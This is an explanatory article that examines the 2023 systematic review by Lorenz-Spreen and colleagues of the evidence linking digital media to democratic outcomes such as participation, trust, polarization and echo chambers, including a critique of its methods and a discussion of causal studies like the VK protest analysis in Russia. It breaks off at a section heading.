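# Digital media and democracy: the 2023 systematic review by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald, Lewandowsky and Hertwig

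## What the review asked and how it was done

Researchers disagree about whether digital media strengthen or weaken democracy. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, examined what the existing evidence supports. They conducted a systematic review, which means they set rules for finding and selecting studies before summarizing them. They collected 496 studies from around the world and sorted the links between digital media and politics by whether each looked good or bad for democracy. Most studies link digital media to more political participation and, less clearly, to more political knowledge, but also to lower trust in institutions and to more polarization, populism and hate.

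### The authors and the dispute

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, the first author, earned a doctorate in theoretical physics in Berlin in 2018 and moved from studying complex systems to studying social networks. He then joined the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, a research group that studies how people make decisions under uncertainty. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, directs the center. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, works on misinformation. Lisa Oswald was a doctoral researcher at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, and later included the review in her dissertation. According to Oswald (2023), in *Public Discourse in Online Environments*, all four designed the study, and she and Lorenz-Spreen selected and coded the literature.

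The project grew out of policy meetings. In *Expert Insights into Social Media and Democracy*, an interview with the German social science data institute GESIS, Lorenz-Spreen (2024) recalled working on a policy brief for the European Union and in a working group at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The question of how online debate affects democracy came up everywhere, and people from different fields gave incompatible answers. Some held that polarization had nothing to do with digital media, while others thought social media was clearly driving it. Earlier reviews could not settle the matter because each covered one topic, such as participation, hate speech or echo chambers, and nobody had compared the findings across topics.

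Lorenz-Spreen et al. posted the review as a preprint on 22 November 2021, and Hendrix (2021) gave an early account of it in *"Cause for Concern" on Role of Digital Media in Decline of Democracy*. The preprint's abstract, available in the Social Science Research Council's *Digital Media and Democracy*, puts the number of articles reviewed at 498; the final count is 496. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the finished paper online on 7 November 2022 and in its January 2023 issue, so later work usually dates it to 2023.

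### The question

The authors preregistered their question and search plan, posting both on a public website in advance. They asked whether, "to what degree and in which contexts", digital media have detrimental effects on democracy. They first examined the direction of the effects, then how it varies with the political setting. They tested no specific hypotheses. Although they asked only about harm, their coding allowed equally for benefits.

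Most of the literature cannot directly answer a question about effects because it is correlational, meaning it shows only that two things vary together. For example, more cars skid on days when more people carry umbrellas, because rain causes both. Causal evidence has to rule out such shared causes. A researcher could test whether umbrellas cause accidents by handing them out on randomly chosen days and seeing whether the number of accidents changed. Correlations in politics can also have a shared cause. People who read political news online may vote more often because the news moved them to, or because they already cared about politics and would have done both anyway.

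Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues first mapped the whole literature, including correlational studies. They then looked closely at the 24 articles that reported causal evidence, either from experiments or from designs that approximate them.

### Search and screening

The authors searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science. Professional librarians helped them write a query in three parts, and an article had to match all three. The first part contained terms for digital media ("social media", "Twitter", "internet"), the second contained terms for political outcomes or features of online content ("populis*", "voting", "hate speech"), and the third contained terms for research methods ("randomiz*", "survey AND data"). The asterisk matches any ending.

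The version of the search query that Oswald prints lists outcomes including polarization, extremism, hate crime, misinformation and political participation, but it has no term for trust. The search could find a study of trust only if the study's record contained one of the listed terms. The authors acknowledge that the search found considerably more studies of participation than of trust or political expression. The number of studies on each outcome therefore reflects the search terms as well as how much research exists.

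The search covered articles published before 15 September 2021 and returned 3,509 records. The two coders divided the titles between them and discarded only those that clearly did not fit, flagging doubtful cases for each other, which left 1,349. Both coders then read the abstracts independently, compared decisions and discussed disagreements. After a further round, in which they applied the exclusion rules more strictly, 474 articles remained. A comparison with the reference lists of earlier reviews added 22 that the search had missed, for a total of 496.

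When the coders first read the abstracts, they agreed on 87% of the articles, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 62% of the abstracts. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.8 for firm conclusions and treated about 0.67 as the lowest tolerable value, so the agreement was modest. However, these figures cover only the decision to keep or drop an article, and the coders settled their differences before going on.

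The authors included only original empirical work published in English-language academic journals, which ruled out theory, simulations, other reviews and preprints. They excluded laboratory experiments and student surveys with fewer than 100 participants because they doubted that such results would hold outside the laboratory or the campus. This threshold did not apply to other kinds of study. They also excluded research on how governments digitize their own procedures, because it does not address how technology affects democracy.

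Some of the included articles broke these rules. The reference list contains a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on social media and xenophobia in Russia, which is also one of the 24 causal studies, and several articles with Spanish titles. These few exceptions among 496 articles hardly affect the totals. The exclusion of unpublished work matters more, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. The authors asked for unpublished studies through large mailing lists and received none that met their criteria, but those criteria already excluded work that existed only as a preprint.

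### From articles to associations

For each article, the coders used a standard form to record the digital medium, the political outcome, the method, the country, any causal claim, and any group for which the result differed. "Digital media" could mean internet access in general, the use of one platform, or exposure to particular content on it. The term included newspapers' websites but not their printed editions.

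The coders drew the outcome categories from the studies instead of setting them beforehand. They recorded each outcome in the original study's words, then grouped the wordings until a small number of distinct categories remained. The ten most frequent categories became the review's political variables. The table gives examples of the measures in each category.

| Political variable | Measures in the group | Change that counts as beneficial |
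|---|---|---|
| Participation | voting, protest, civic engagement, liking or sharing political messages | more |
| Trust | trust in government, media, health policy | more |
| Knowledge | political knowledge, learning about issues | more |
| Diversity of news exposure | news consumption, selective exposure, news avoidance | more |
| Expression | political expression, sharing news, self-censorship | more |
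| Polarization | divided opinion, hostile debate, dislike of the other side | less |
| Populism | populist messages, support and votes for populist parties | less |
| Homophily | echo chambers, networks of like-minded people | less |
| Hate | hate speech, incivility, hostility to minorities | less |
| Misinformation | its volume, sharing and spread | less |

These groups are broad enough that liking a politician's post and marching against an oppressive regime both count as participation. Oswald lists only three of the polarization measurements as affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, and 37 as polarization in general. Readers who take "polarization" to mean mutual hatred between parties will therefore overestimate how much of it the studies measured.

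The authors found 354 associations between digital media and these ten variables. An article that examined two of the variables contributed two associations. There were 496 articles, so at least 142 contributed none.

The authors then labelled each association according to whether its direction agreed with the principles of liberal democracy. The statistical sign alone would have been confusing, because a positive association can be good or bad depending on the outcome. For example, if studies found that people who use social media more also post more hate speech and are more likely to vote, both associations would be positive, but the first would be labelled "detrimental" and the second "beneficial". Where a study found no link, the coders recorded no association.

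Both coders re-coded a tenth of the sample to test how consistently they coded. In *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) later found a few minor coding errors that did not change the main results.

Normally an article had to measure both a digital medium and a political outcome, but the authors made an exception for studies of a single online feature, such as the amount of hate speech on a platform. Such a study can measure how much hate speech there is, but it has no baseline for judging whether there would be less without the platform. The authors concede that many articles lacked such a baseline, especially those on news exposure, homophily, misinformation and hate.

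### Falling trust under an autocracy

In the Max Planck Society's *How dangerous is digital media for democracy?*, Lorenz-Spreen praised the review because it "allows objective conclusions to be drawn" in a partisan debate. The public protocol and open data support that description, but the labels support it less well because each depends on a view of what democracy needs. The authors acknowledged that, although they tried to avoid value judgments, their question required some. Most of these are easy to defend, since few people would argue that democracy gains from ignorance or hate crime.

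A loss of trust is hard to classify as good or bad for democracy. Citizens of an established democracy who stop trusting the courts and parliament may stop accepting their decisions, but in a dictatorship, people who stop trusting the government may be judging it more accurately, and widespread distrust may be a step toward a freer system.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues addressed the problem in their figure on the causal studies. They separated established democracies from emerging democracies and authoritarian regimes, using the Liberal Democracy Index, a country score from the Varieties of Democracy research project. They used a fourth color, purple, for effects whose meaning depends on the regime, and left readers to interpret those effects.

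The count of all 354 associations appears to make no such allowance, since the figures for the full sample have only three classes: detrimental, no association and beneficial. The passage on trust also suggests this. It lists eight articles as detrimental for trust in governments and politics, but one of them is cited again in the next paragraph as evidence from authoritarian regimes in Asia. Another is a study of Malaysia, where internet access reduced support for a government that the authors themselves describe as authoritarian and populist. By the logic of the purple class, neither article should be counted as simply detrimental.

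This coding makes digital media look somewhat worse in autocracies than a more careful coding would. The review already finds that benefits appear mostly outside the established democracies, so a correction would probably make that contrast stronger.

As with trust, whether more participation is beneficial depends on the circumstances. Protest is a form of participation, and the scheme counts more participation as beneficial, whatever the protesters want. Yet the authors mention the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021 as an example of what digital media can help to incite.

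### Counting directions

Once every association had a label, the authors counted how many pointed each way. This method, called direction counting or vote counting, ignores the size of the effects, so the count can point one way when the average effect points the other. In an invented example, ten studies measure how digital media change voter turnout. Eight find that turnout falls by 0.1 percentage points, and two find that it rises by five. The count is 8 to 2 against digital media, but if the studies are equally large and equally good, the average effect is a rise of 0.92 percentage points.

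Counting also gives every study equal weight, although the articles in the review range from surveys of a few hundred people to analyses of the online traces of millions. A careful experiment counts for no more than a loose correlation. Counting can also miss small effects. If digital media lower trust slightly, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the change, about seven studies in ten will report no association.

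The usual remedy is a meta-analysis, which converts all results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Lorenz-Spreen and his colleagues said this was impossible because their evidence came from self-report surveys, network analyses, records of the websites people visited, and field experiments, which have no common unit. They described this limitation as a trade-off for the review's breadth and asked the field to agree on shared measures.

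The reply is convincing for the ten variables taken together, because voter turnout and the structure of a Twitter network cannot be measured on the same scale. It is weaker for single outcomes. The review cites several meta-analyses of digital media and participation, so pooling was feasible at least there, for a narrower set of studies. Because the review did not pool results, it does not answer the "to what degree" part of its preregistered question. A long bar in its charts means that many studies agree on a direction, whether the effect is tiny or large.

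The coders also took most of the associations from abstracts, which are researchers' summaries of their own work. They opened the full text when an abstract lacked information they needed, and to record sample sizes, conflicts of interest and similar signs of quality. Abstracts report clear findings more readily than null results and secondary outcomes, which may be one reason why the review contains relatively few null results. The protocol also included an in-depth analysis of confounding variables, the equivalents of the rain in the umbrella example, but the authors had to drop it because there were too many articles.

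The reviewers read the 24 causal articles in full. For each article, they drew a small diagram showing the supposed cause, the outcome, any step in between and any group in which the effect differed, along with the country and the method.

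## What the full body of studies shows, by outcome and by region

Most of the associations Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted between digital media use and political participation are beneficial, while the great majority for trust, polarization, populism and hate are detrimental. The findings for the other outcomes are less clear. The table shows the direction of the associations for all ten outcomes and the measures the studies used most often.

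| Political variable | Direction of the associations | Most common measures (number of measurements) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | mostly beneficial | political participation (78), general participation (29), voting (21), civic engagement (13), protest (13) |
| Knowledge | leaning beneficial | political knowledge (35), general knowledge (5) |
| Diversity of news exposure | leaning beneficial | selective exposure (24), news consumption (20), news exposure (11) |
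| Expression | split | political expression (13), news sharing (4) |
| Trust | overwhelmingly detrimental | trust in media (8), general trust (6), trust in government (5) |
| Polarization | mostly detrimental | general polarization (37), polarized news or debate (6), divided opinion (5) |
| Populism | mostly detrimental | populist content (10), populist support (7) |
| Hate | mostly detrimental | hate speech (9), incivility (5) |
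| Misinformation | mostly detrimental | volume (13), general (10) |
| Homophily | detrimental, less consistent | echo chambers (23), network structure (13), homophily (9) |

The counts of measures come from the manuscript that Oswald prints. They add up to more than the 354 associations in the tally, so they must include some measurements that are not in it.

### Participation, knowledge and expression

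The review shows the number of associations in each direction as bars, mostly without figures. One bar is too tall for its axis and is labelled 87, and only participation has enough measurements to fill it. The authors' figures on open data add up to 122 beneficial and 47 detrimental associations for participation, knowledge, news exposure, expression and trust together. If 87 of the 122 beneficial associations concern participation, it accounts for most of them, and the other four outcomes share only about 35. Those four outcomes also have at least 20 of the detrimental associations, since no other bar rises much above 25.

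That finding agrees with earlier meta-analyses. However, only 21 of the more than 150 participation measurements are of voting. Most of the evidence also comes from surveys in which people report both their media use and their political activity. Someone who exaggerates how closely they follow politics online may also exaggerate how often they vote or volunteer, which would create a correlation between the two answers.

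According to Oswald, internet access is mostly associated with more political knowledge, while the findings for social media are mixed. Social media can distract people from politics or give them the impression that important news will reach them anyway, so that they stop looking for it. Lee (2020) found that this "news finds me" perception helps explain why some social media users know less about politics. In the Netherlands, Boukes (2019) found that politically interested people learned more about current affairs when they used Twitter, but that the opposite held for Facebook.

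Studies disagree about whether digital media encourage people to express political opinions. Findings of a detrimental effect fit an older theory called the spiral of silence, in which people who believe their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it look even less popular and silences others who share it. Social media may strengthen this process because users can immediately see how many people like or attack a post.

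### Trust, polarization and populism

Studies link digital media to lower trust in governments, in the media, in other people and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, in vaccines. The evidence is consistent but limited, with few measurements of trust in government in particular. But Huber and colleagues (2019) found in a survey of several countries that social media use was associated with more trust in science, and two studies by Placek (2017 and 2018) found that trust in democracy rose with digital media use in Central and Eastern Europe. These findings need not contradict the main pattern, since citizens can lose trust in their government while gaining trust in democracy as a system.

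Zimmermann and Kohring (2020) studied trust and populism before the 2017 German election using a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Trust declined as people used more digital media, and the decline was associated with a turn toward the AfD, a hard-right populist party. A panel helps establish which change came first, but it cannot fully rule out the reverse explanation, that people who already distrust politicians and newspapers go online to find other sources.

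About half of the measurements of populism concern what populists post and how they campaign, and the rest concern votes or support. Studies of posts and campaigns can show that populists do well on social media without showing that social media create more populists. The AfD, for example, was more active online than other German parties, though automated accounts may have produced some of that activity. If its support grew among internet users, the cause may have been the party's effort more than the medium. A minority of studies found no link between digital media and populism, or a negative one, including a Japanese study in which internet exposure was associated with more tolerance toward foreigners.

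Most studies of polarization also point toward harm, although some found balanced online debate, and comparisons between countries gave different results in different places.

### The echo chamber puzzle

The findings on news exposure lean beneficial, while those on homophily, the tendency to connect with like-minded people, lean detrimental. Both can be true because the studies measure different things. Researchers who record the websites people visit or ask about their news habits find varied news diets, and several studies show that search engines and social media make these diets more varied. Researchers studying homophily map who interacts with whom, mostly on Twitter, and find clusters of like-minded people.

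Both findings can be true of the same person, who may repost only political allies on Twitter but also read a mainstream newspaper, watch public television and come across opposing arguments in search results. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggested that varied news exposure might explain the gains in knowledge, and that like-minded clusters might contribute to hate speech. To test this, researchers would have to link each person's browsing records to their social media behavior. In his 2024 interview, Lorenz-Spreen said he still wanted to understand the discrepancy.

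Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, traced much of the disagreement about echo chambers to measurement. They reviewed 129 studies published through 2023, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Network studies usually found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's whole media diet, including television and newspapers, usually did not.

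The usual network method helps to explain the difference. Researchers download records of interactions from a platform and map them as a network, with users as points and interactions as lines. An algorithm then looks for groups whose members connect more with each other than with outsiders, and the researchers choose a threshold above which a group counts as an echo chamber. This method does not capture what users read elsewhere. The results also depend on which type of interaction the researchers use. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025), a survey of polarization research around the world, notes that reposts make communities look isolated, while mentions and follows show more contact between opponents, much of it hostile.

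Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the evidence overall supports the echo chamber hypothesis. Their count is weaker support than it appears, because 85 of the 129 studies used the kind of computational methods that tend to find echo chambers. They also counted a study as supportive if it identified clusters of users with shared values or beliefs, which is much easier to show than that people rarely meet other views. The majority could have been different with more surveys and a stricter definition.

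Most studies examined Twitter or Facebook, largely because researchers could get data from them, and only seven used computational methods to compare platforms. Studies of Reddit, where users follow topics more than people, mostly found little sign of echo chambers. The homophily result in the 2022 review therefore applies more to Twitter than to digital media in general.

### The missing offline baseline

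To say that digital media increase homophily, researchers need to know what share of people's contacts would be like-minded without digital media. Suppose that 70% of a person's online contacts share their politics. If 50% of their family, neighbors and colleagues do, social media have made their circle more politically uniform, but if 80% do, social media have made it more mixed. A network study that reports only the 70% cannot show which is true. Falkenberg and colleagues point out that some people may be more isolated offline.

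Hate speech and misinformation raise the same difficulty. Platforms store posts, so researchers can count the hateful or false ones, but there is no comparable record of everyday conversation before the internet. About 50 articles in the review measured only a feature of online content, so for these outcomes "detrimental" often means that researchers found the problem online, whether or not digital media made it worse.

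The missing baseline affects even some experiments on polarization. Levy (2021) found that people who saw news from the opposing side on Facebook came to dislike that side less. This result implies that Facebook reduces polarization if it shows people more opposing news than they would otherwise see, and increases it if it shows them less.

### Differences between regions

The review's maps show benefits mainly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and harms mainly in Europe, the United States and, in part, Russia. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development highlighted this contrast when it announced the results. According to the review's abstract, researchers often found benefits in autocracies too, but the results are mixed for China and Russia, which rank lowest on the Liberal Democracy Index among the countries shown.

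The contrast could arise even if digital media had the same effects everywhere. Suppose they increase both participation and polarization in every country, but researchers in Brazil study only participation and researchers in the United States study only polarization. A map of the results would show benefits in Brazil and harms in the United States.

The review maps participation, trust, knowledge, news exposure and expression separately from hate, polarization, populism, homophily and misinformation. This prevents a direct comparison between participation in one country and polarization in another. However, the first map still combines participation, where most results are beneficial, with trust, where most are detrimental, so a country looks better if more of its studies measured participation. The second map may show no harms in some places because few researchers looked for them, as Lorenz-Spreen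 et al. acknowledge for authoritarian countries. Few studies cover Africa, and one of them, Workneh (2021) on Ethiopia, is among the review's evidence for growing hostility between groups.

Research on polarization covers countries unevenly. Falkenberg and colleagues found 1,309 papers that used the term "political polarization" in their title or abstract and named a country, and half of them named the United States. The United States is unusual in having two dominant parties, and among 12 wealthy countries it had the largest rise in affective polarization over the past 40 years. Results from the United States may therefore be a poor guide even to other established democracies.

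Methods also differ between countries. Lorenz-Spreen observed that researchers in countries with less funding rely more often on surveys, probably because field experiments cost more. He also suggested that the positive findings from emerging democracies might reflect later adoption of the technology, or later research on it. Western observers were once optimistic about social media too, and the review found that the share of detrimental and null results rose slightly over time. Some of the apparent difference between regions could therefore reflect different stages of adoption or research.

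Researchers in autocracies may also face reprisals. Lorenz-Spreen noticed that some studies from Russia and China described places and politically active people only vaguely, apparently to avoid conflict with the regime. He called the use of state-controlled platforms for social control a blind spot. If the most serious harms under such regimes are also the most dangerous to study, the literature will understate them. However, the review codes lost trust in authoritarian governments as harmful, which tends to overstate harm.

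The best way to test whether effects really differ between countries is to measure the same outcome in the same way in each. Falkenberg and colleagues describe a rare case of this, in which people in the United States and in Bosnia and Herzegovina stopped using Facebook. Polarization fell in the United States and rose in Bosnia, possibly because many Bosnians had little offline contact with other ethnic groups. This supports the idea that the effects depend on the country, but the suggested reason is social contact, not the level of democracy. Within Europe, right-leaning digital media increased far-right votes especially in the south, while public broadcasting and high journalistic standards appear to have limited the effect in the north.

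The regional evidence supports the claim that results from one country may not hold in another, but it does not establish that digital media generally help emerging democracies and harm established ones.

### Checks for bias

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also examined whether weaknesses in the studies could have biased the results. Researchers had made their data public for only 79 of the 354 measurements. For the group of outcomes that includes participation and trust, studies without open data reported 103 beneficial and 33 detrimental associations (76% beneficial), while studies with open data reported 19 beneficial and 14 detrimental (58% beneficial). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if open data made no difference.

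The gap could mean that less transparent studies exaggerate the benefits. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggested a more innocent explanation. Researchers who survey participation often do not share their data, and participation is the outcome with the most beneficial results. This is plausible because participation accounts for a large share of the beneficial associations, but only a comparison of participation studies with and without open data could confirm it. For the other group of outcomes, the review found no clear difference between studies with and without open data.

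Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Of the 354 measurements, 13 came from preregistered research, and of these 9 were detrimental, 3 were beneficial and 1 showed no direction. Large surveys with randomly selected participants also reported relatively few benefits, and Lorenz-Spreen said that negative results were slightly more common in studies with very large samples. These results suggest that the full count makes digital media look slightly better than they are. Each result is weak evidence, though, partly because the larger and more transparent studies may have examined different outcomes. Data from platforms are also biased, because the company decides what researchers can see.

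The low number of null results is harder to interpret, because unpublished null results can make an effect look much more common than it is. Suppose that digital media have no effect on trust, and that 100 teams test for one using the usual statistical threshold. About five will find a link by chance. If only those five publish, a review will include five links and no null results. But chance findings should point in both directions about equally often, so unpublished null results alone cannot explain why nearly all the published associations with trust are detrimental. To produce that pattern, researchers or journals would also have to favor findings of harm.

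The check for conflicts of interest was the least informative. Researchers clearly stated that they had no conflict for 143 of the 354 measurements and declared one for 9, leaving 202 without a clear statement. Results did not differ strikingly between articles with and without a statement. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) shows why such statements are an unreliable guide. The team searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking researchers on 295 papers in leading journals to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with such a tie.

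Most of the articles in the 2022 review appeared in more specialized journals, where ties to industry may be less common. Even accurate disclosure of these ties would not show whether companies influence which questions researchers ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This kind of influence would not show up in a count of beneficial and detrimental findings, because the count includes only the studies that researchers chose to do.

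## What the causal studies show, in the review and since

Only 24 of the 496 articles in the review report causal evidence. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues concluded that the causal results mostly match the correlational ones, with digital media increasing participation and knowledge but also increasing polarization and reducing trust. The causal evidence on participation is fairly good. The evidence on polarization comes almost entirely from the United States, and there is little causal evidence on trust in political institutions.

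The review's summary figure, which Oswald reprints, shows that nine of the 24 studies took place in the United States and none in Africa or the Middle East. The reviewers left out studies of voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, because a meta-analysis already covered them. They did not define the causal group very precisely, since their text on causal findings also cites studies missing from the figure, such as Lee's work on the "news finds me" perception.

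### How the studies separate cause from correlation

Seven of the 24 studies are field experiments, in which researchers change something in people's everyday lives and randomly choose who gets the change. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike in age, political interest and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them must come from the change. Bond and colleagues (2012) ran such an experiment with 61 million people on Facebook, varying whether users saw "I voted" messages. An eighth study, on looking up political information online, is also an experiment.

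Researchers cannot randomly give broadband to some regions, so ten studies rely at least partly on an instrument, which is something that changes how much people use digital media but has no other connection to the political outcome. If the outcome changes along with the instrument, digital media must be the reason. Researchers calculate the size of the effect by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on media use.

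The same division helps when some participants in an experiment don't do what they were asked. Suppose researchers ask a random group to leave Facebook, half of them do, and the whole group's average score on a polarization scale falls by two points. If the request affected only those who left, their scores must have fallen by four points on average.

The other six studies use matching, panel designs or both. Researchers who use matching compare people who differ in their media use but are similar in every measured characteristic. Bekmagambetov (2018), for example, compared students in Kazakhstan and found that those who saw critical information on social media trusted political institutions less and protested more. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as a long-standing dislike of the government that leads a student both to read critical posts and to protest.

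Panel designs follow the same people or places over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant. Poy and Schüller (2020) used this approach to study the spread of broadband in part of Italy and found that it increased voter turnout. But something else may change at the same time. If broadband arrives together with new businesses and younger residents, for example, turnout might have risen without it.

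### An instrument at work: VK and protest in Russia

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in the parliamentary elections. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, asked whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. They could not simply compare cities, because a city with many young, educated residents might have both more VK users and more protesters.

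The instrument comes from the early history of the social network VK. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited other students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives at home were then more likely to join, so VK grew faster in the cities the students came from. Five years later, the number of Durov's fellow students from a city still predicted how many people used VK there.

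Cities that send many students to a leading university may also be more politically active. Enikolopov and his co-authors therefore controlled for the number of students from each city who had attended that university several years earlier or later. Those students came from similar places but were not at the university when Durov sent out his invitations.

Across 625 cities, a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The researchers also checked whether cities with many VK users had always been more prone to protest. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the late Soviet period, labor protests between 1997 and 2002, or social protests in 2005. When they repeated the first step with more than 60 other Russian universities, few had cohorts as strongly linked to VK use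 as Durov's own.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova later discovered that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which affected two of their control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Their *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that the instrument hardly predicted VK use once they had corrected the distances. The instrument's coefficient fell from 0.132 to 0.029, and a common measure of its strength, which researchers usually want to be at least 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. Because the method divides by the instrument's effect on VK use, the estimated effect on protest jumped to about 21 percentage points for every 10% more users, an estimate too uncertain to be informative.

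The authors blamed the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances, which the statistical model cannot easily tell apart. They replaced these distances with driving distances, arguing that students at the time traveled by road more than by air. This made the instrument stronger than in the original paper and gave an effect of 4.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 11.6. Protests took place in about 13% of the cities, so this is a large effect.

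Their explanation leaves some doubt. Nearly identical control variables usually make the estimates for those variables imprecise, but here both distances predicted VK use quite precisely. The instrument's margin of error also stayed about the same while its coefficient shrank. Perhaps VK was simply more popular in cities that are closer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow. The number of Durov's fellow students also still predicted protest in this version, although it no longer predicted VK use. This casts some doubt on the design, which assumes that the students affected protest only through VK. In the authors' favor, the results also return when they control only for the distance to Saint Petersburg. The study is still good evidence that VK increased protest, but it is less secure than the original paper suggested.

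VK increased the vote for the ruling side rather than turning its users against the government. In the corrected estimates, 10% more users raised Vladimir Putin's share in 2012 by about one percentage point. Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK mainly helped people who were already dissatisfied to organize. The effect on protest was greater in larger cities, where coordination is harder. Among these cities, protest was weaker in those where users were split between VK and Facebook. People discussed the election fraud on both networks, so the split should not have mattered if information had been the main cause.

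The review's figure shows the effect on protest but omits the higher support for an authoritarian government and the lack of evidence for polarization. Bursztyn and colleagues (2019), who include two of the same authors, used the same instrument and found that VK also increased ethnic hate crime in parts of Russia where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was greatest for crimes with several perpetrators, which again suggests that the network helped people coordinate, and this seems to be the source of both the benefit and the harm.

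### Participation, trust and populism

The experiment by Bond and colleagues supports the finding on participation most directly, because it randomly assigned who saw the messages and the messages increased voting. However, it tested a deliberate appeal to vote rather than everyday use of Facebook. By contrast, Geraci and colleagues (2022) found that broadband reduced political participation in the United Kingdom, possibly because people spent the time online instead. The effect of digital media on participation may therefore depend on how people use them.

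In experiments on leaving Facebook, Allcott and colleagues (2020) in the United States and Asimovic and colleagues (2021) in Bosnia and Herzegovina both found that people who stayed knew more about current events. Because the two countries are very different, the matching results are good evidence for the review's tentative conclusion about knowledge.

The causal evidence on trust is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Lorenz-Spreen et al. warned that digital media are eroding trust in political institutions, "the glue that keeps democracies together". But the causal studies of trust in government or political institutions come from China and Kazakhstan, where a loss of trust is open to interpretation. In established democracies, Guess and colleagues (2021) measured trust in the mainstream media, and Geraci and colleagues measured trust in other people. Only Sabatini and Sarracino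 (2019), who studied social network users in Italy, also covered trust in institutions.

Using broadband coverage as an instrument, Schaub and Morisi (2020) found that internet use increased votes for populist parties in Italy and Germany. Miner (2015), also using an instrument, found that the internet reduced support for the populist government in Malaysia. These results would be consistent if the internet helps challengers more than populists as such, because the European populists were mostly attacking established parties, while the Malaysian populists were in power. The Russian results do not fit this explanation, since VK increased support for the incumbents.

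### Why experiments on polarization disagree

The studies of polarization differ in what they changed and what they measured. Two are the experiments on leaving Facebook. Bail and colleagues (2018) exposed Twitter users to opposing views, and Levy (2021) exposed Facebook users to news from the opposing political side. Guess and colleagues changed people's browser settings so that they saw more partisan news, and Lelkes and colleagues (2017) studied access to broadband.

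| Study | Country | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | United States | opposing views on Twitter | more polarization |
| Levy | United States | opposing news outlets on Facebook | less dislike of the other side |
| Allcott and colleagues | United States | use of Facebook | use increased polarization |
| Lelkes and colleagues | United States | broadband availability | more dislike of the other side |
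| Guess and colleagues | United States | partisan news in the browser | no substantial shift in opinions |
| Asimovic and colleagues | Bosnia and Herzegovina | use of Facebook | use improved attitudes toward other ethnic groups |

Bail and Levy both showed people content from the other side, with seemingly opposite results, but the content differed. Twitter users saw opponents' opinions, while Facebook users saw articles from news outlets. A post that mocks one's own party may provoke more resistance than a news report with an unfamiliar slant. The outcomes also differed, as Bail and colleagues measured how liberal or conservative people's views were, while Levy found less dislike of the other side but no change in political opinions. Both results may be right, because someone can become firmer in their views and still dislike opponents less.

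Studies of the internet and studies of social media can also reach different results because broadband gives people access to films, shopping and newspapers as well as social networks. Geraci and colleagues found that broadband had no effect on trust in other people, while Sabatini and Sarracino found that social networks reduced it. If only some online activities damage trust, a study of broadband will combine their effects with those of many harmless ones.

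A study's length also affects what it can detect. Experiments last weeks or months (Levy's lasted two months), while studies of broadband can cover years. People who leave Facebook for a few weeks keep the opinions, friends and news habits they acquired there, so these experiments measure the effect of taking a break, not how users would have developed without the platform. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, the long-term effect was a loss of trust in the mainstream media, which a study of immediate changes in opinion would have missed.

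Averages can hide differences between groups. If a treatment moves half the participants two points left and the other half two points right, the average change is zero even though they have become more divided. Effects differed by political orientation in the studies by Bail, Allcott, and Schaub and Morisi, and in Bosnia they differed by the ethnic mix of people's surroundings. The clearest conclusion from the table is therefore only that, in the United States, using Facebook and having broadband increased polarization by some measures.

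### From individuals to whole societies

Even a perfect experiment on individuals cannot show what digital media do to a whole society. When a few thousand people leave Facebook, politicians still write for its audience, editors still choose headlines that will spread there, and the participants' friends still talk about what they saw there. If the platform has made politics more hostile for everybody, the people who leave will experience that hostility too, so comparing them with those who stay will miss this part of the effect.

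In the Russian study, for example, VK affected protest only in cities where its use had passed a certain level. An experiment that persuaded a few people to join VK in a city with hardly any users would have found no effect, because they would have had almost nobody to organize with. Enikolopov and his co-authors compared whole cities, so they could detect an effect that depends on many people using the same network.

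Comparisons of cities or regions include effects on the whole community, but they depend on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test, as the trouble with the distances shows. Experiments and comparisons are most convincing when they agree, as they do on participation. The Facebook experiment and the Russian comparison both found that social media mobilized people, though to take part in different ways.

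### Two studies the search missed

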